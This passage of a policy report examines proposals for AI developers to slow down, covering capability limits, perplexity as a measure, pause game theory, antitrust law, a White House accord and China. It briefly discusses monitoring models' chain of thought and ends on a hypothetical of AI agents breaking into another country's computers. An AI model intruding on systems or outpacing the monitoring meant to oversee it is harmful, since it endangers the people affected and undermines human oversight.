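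Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, criticises Amodei's plan from the opposite direction. He says Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. The second complaint is partly fair. Small companies would be exempt at first, but one that caught up with Anthropic would suddenly need the lawyers and auditors Anthropic already has.

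The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. This may improve the chances of a law, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

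Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they say, the test should be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

Amodei wants the law to specify when a company must stop, whereas Altman and Brockman would rely on standards shared between developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. Until someone settles these questions, their proposal gives companies little reason to behave differently. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI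 Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

The two men say they want common standards because OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable rules. They say the company's September pause had a "real competitive cost".

### Perplexity as a measure

To enforce a capability limit, companies need a way to measure capability. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text it was not trained on and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next.

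Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of one-half the first time and one-eighth the second. These probabilities multiply to one-sixteenth, the same as if it had given each token one-quarter. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, measured on its internal code. The second column below shows its figures converted back into perplexity, assuming it uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

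| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, which could reason productively step by step |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki expects the next ones to surprise people too, and they may include abilities that developers do not test for. He also thinks that as early as 2027 AI might make a rush of discoveries about pretraining, as it has in mathematics, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring could keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree not to go below a set perplexity until monitoring reaches a definite milestone, such as a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought.

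Pachocki admits the measure has several weaknesses. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Text is never fully predictable, so there is a lowest possible score, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger jumps in ability.

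Perplexity's most serious weakness as a speed limit is that it does not measure what developers do after pretraining. Reasoning at length makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made most of the progress that followed. Pachocki would use perplexity together with other measurements, which should reduce this problem.

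Comparing companies may be easier than it seems. Microsoft's AI division measured one of its models on OpenAI's test data and got 0.819, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. But a company near an agreed limit would want its models to look less capable, and could submit a weaker one for testing. To catch this, an evaluator would have to know about every model the company had.

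OpenAI gave its rivals useful information by publishing its scores. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint easier when they know about each other's unreleased products, so publishing scores could encourage restraint even if firms never agree on a limit.

### How "we slow if you do" works

Anthropic has said it would expect to pause if its main rivals verifiably did too. A conditional promise like this can change what a rival stands to gain. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this account, two careful developers get 3 each, two fast ones get 2 each, and a developer that is fast while the other is careful gets 4. If B believes that A will be careful only as long as B is, B can't expect to be the only fast developer for long.

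Whether the promise works depends on how long B could cheat without being caught. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and A and B agree to be careful for a year. B gets 36 if it keeps the agreement. If B cheats from the first day and A finds out after three months, B gets 4 a month for three months and 2 a month for the other nine, a total of 30. If A takes eight months to find out, B gets 40. B does better by cheating whenever the cheating would stay hidden for more than half the remaining time.

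A fixed end date for an agreement is risky. If it takes three months to catch a cheat, side B would gain by cheating at any point in the last six months. Side A can work this out too and may cheat first. An agreement is more stable if it ends when safety research reaches some goal and neither side knows when that will be. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who judges disputes.

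The calculation also assumes that A can catch up once it discovers the cheating. If recursive self-improvement gave B a permanent lead within three months, A would need to find out in weeks or days.

A would therefore need to know whether B was training a large model, including on rented computers, and whether B was already using an unreleased model for research. It would also need to know how many chips B had and what B was using them for, which is hard to tell from outside. Embedded evaluators could read B's records and talk to its engineers, although a company determined to cheat might run the work somewhere the evaluators did not know about.

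Inspection matters because the leaders of these companies do not trust each other much. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk has fallen out with Altman. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly backed Amodei the day his September essay came out, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman promised only to let evaluators in, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" without proposing anything himself.

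### Is it legal to slow down together?

Even companies that trusted each other might break American law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the companies' reasons. These include bare agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

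Felstead writes that firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

Felstead also examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be legally safer than a contract among the companies. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might see little difference between the two arrangements.

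Other lawyers are less worried. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are legal. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created the difficulty by talking about slowing down rather than about joint safety procedures that happened to delay some releases.

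Even joint safety procedures can break the law. A group of carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required. An agreement on AI safety should therefore set a minimum that any company is free to exceed.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. David Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using safety as a pretext for a cartel.

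Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. But the precedent he mentioned, a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks, does not settle whether companies may agree on when to release a model.

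A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department restarted this service in July 2026, then in August withdrew an assurance it had given another company in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Such an assurance also would not stop private lawsuits.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced what subscribers get for their money. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the plaintiffs rely mainly on the chief executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September. The claim looks weak on the available evidence, because none of the chief executives promised in those replies to slow down by any amount.

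The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules. Their lawyer says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. This objection is reasonable, because companies that set the pace among themselves might choose one that suits their profits. Amodei's proposed law would largely avoid both this objection and the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

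The law also does not stop anyone from taking the first steps. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation. Any company can let evaluators in, publish its perplexity or delay one of its own models.

### Companies that keep going

Hassabis backed Amodei's call in September, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but by the end of the month it had paused further frontier releases until it became better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker.

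These companies had no agreement to break, but each release still makes it harder for the others to believe that everyone will slow down. In an assurance game, that belief keeps a developer careful. Meta is a clearer obstacle because Zuckerberg has said that companies should set their own pace without coordinating.

### What Washington has done

Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown and called the alarm behind them a hoax. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

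The one-page Accord commits each company to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computer systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor are each to check that the monitoring works, and a board committee is to review the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. There is no penalty for breaking the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

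The Accord does not directly slow the race, because it doesn't limit what companies build or how fast they build it. But Google and Meta signed it, and an auditor who already works inside every leading American company could later verify a slowdown.

On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed on dates. By 31 December they are to hire their auditors and form their internal teams. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). It is therefore too early to judge whether the companies will keep their promises.

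Also on 3 December, the Justice Department published guidance that cites the Accord's call for rigorous internal controls. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department will prosecute crimes involving AI but will not act as a "general regulator". The guidance might give the Accord a little more force if, after something goes wrong, prosecutors are less lenient with a company that ignored the Accord.

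Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force in October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the force's purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", so it is unlikely to recommend a slowdown. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the force has asked the president's council of science advisers to study the risks. One of the council's two chairs is David Sacks, who had accused the companies of building a cartel.

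### Would China slow down too?

Trump and others who oppose a slowdown say it would give China the lead. This is a strong objection to a long American pause that China did not join, because Amodei himself puts the American lead at a year or less. It is a much weaker objection to six weeks of extra security work, which might even protect the lead by making models harder to steal. Amodei also argues that export controls can hold China back while American companies take reasonable precautions.

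The export controls make the third step harder. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Chinese state media described the September call for a slowdown as a response to Chinese competition and pointed out that Amodei openly wanted to widen the American lead. China Daily compared his plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

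The United States and China are nowhere near a "we slow if you do" agreement. China's leaders would have little reason to accept a limit that kept them permanently behind, so the United States would have to offer something China wanted, such as a limit on the largest American training runs or access to more chips. Each government would also have to let foreigners inspect some of its most closely guarded data centres.

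The United States and China have agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, which the United States announced after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026. The next exchange is due by November. Neither arrangement limits what anyone builds, but the channel could still prevent one of the accidents that Scharre fears. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers, its government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack.
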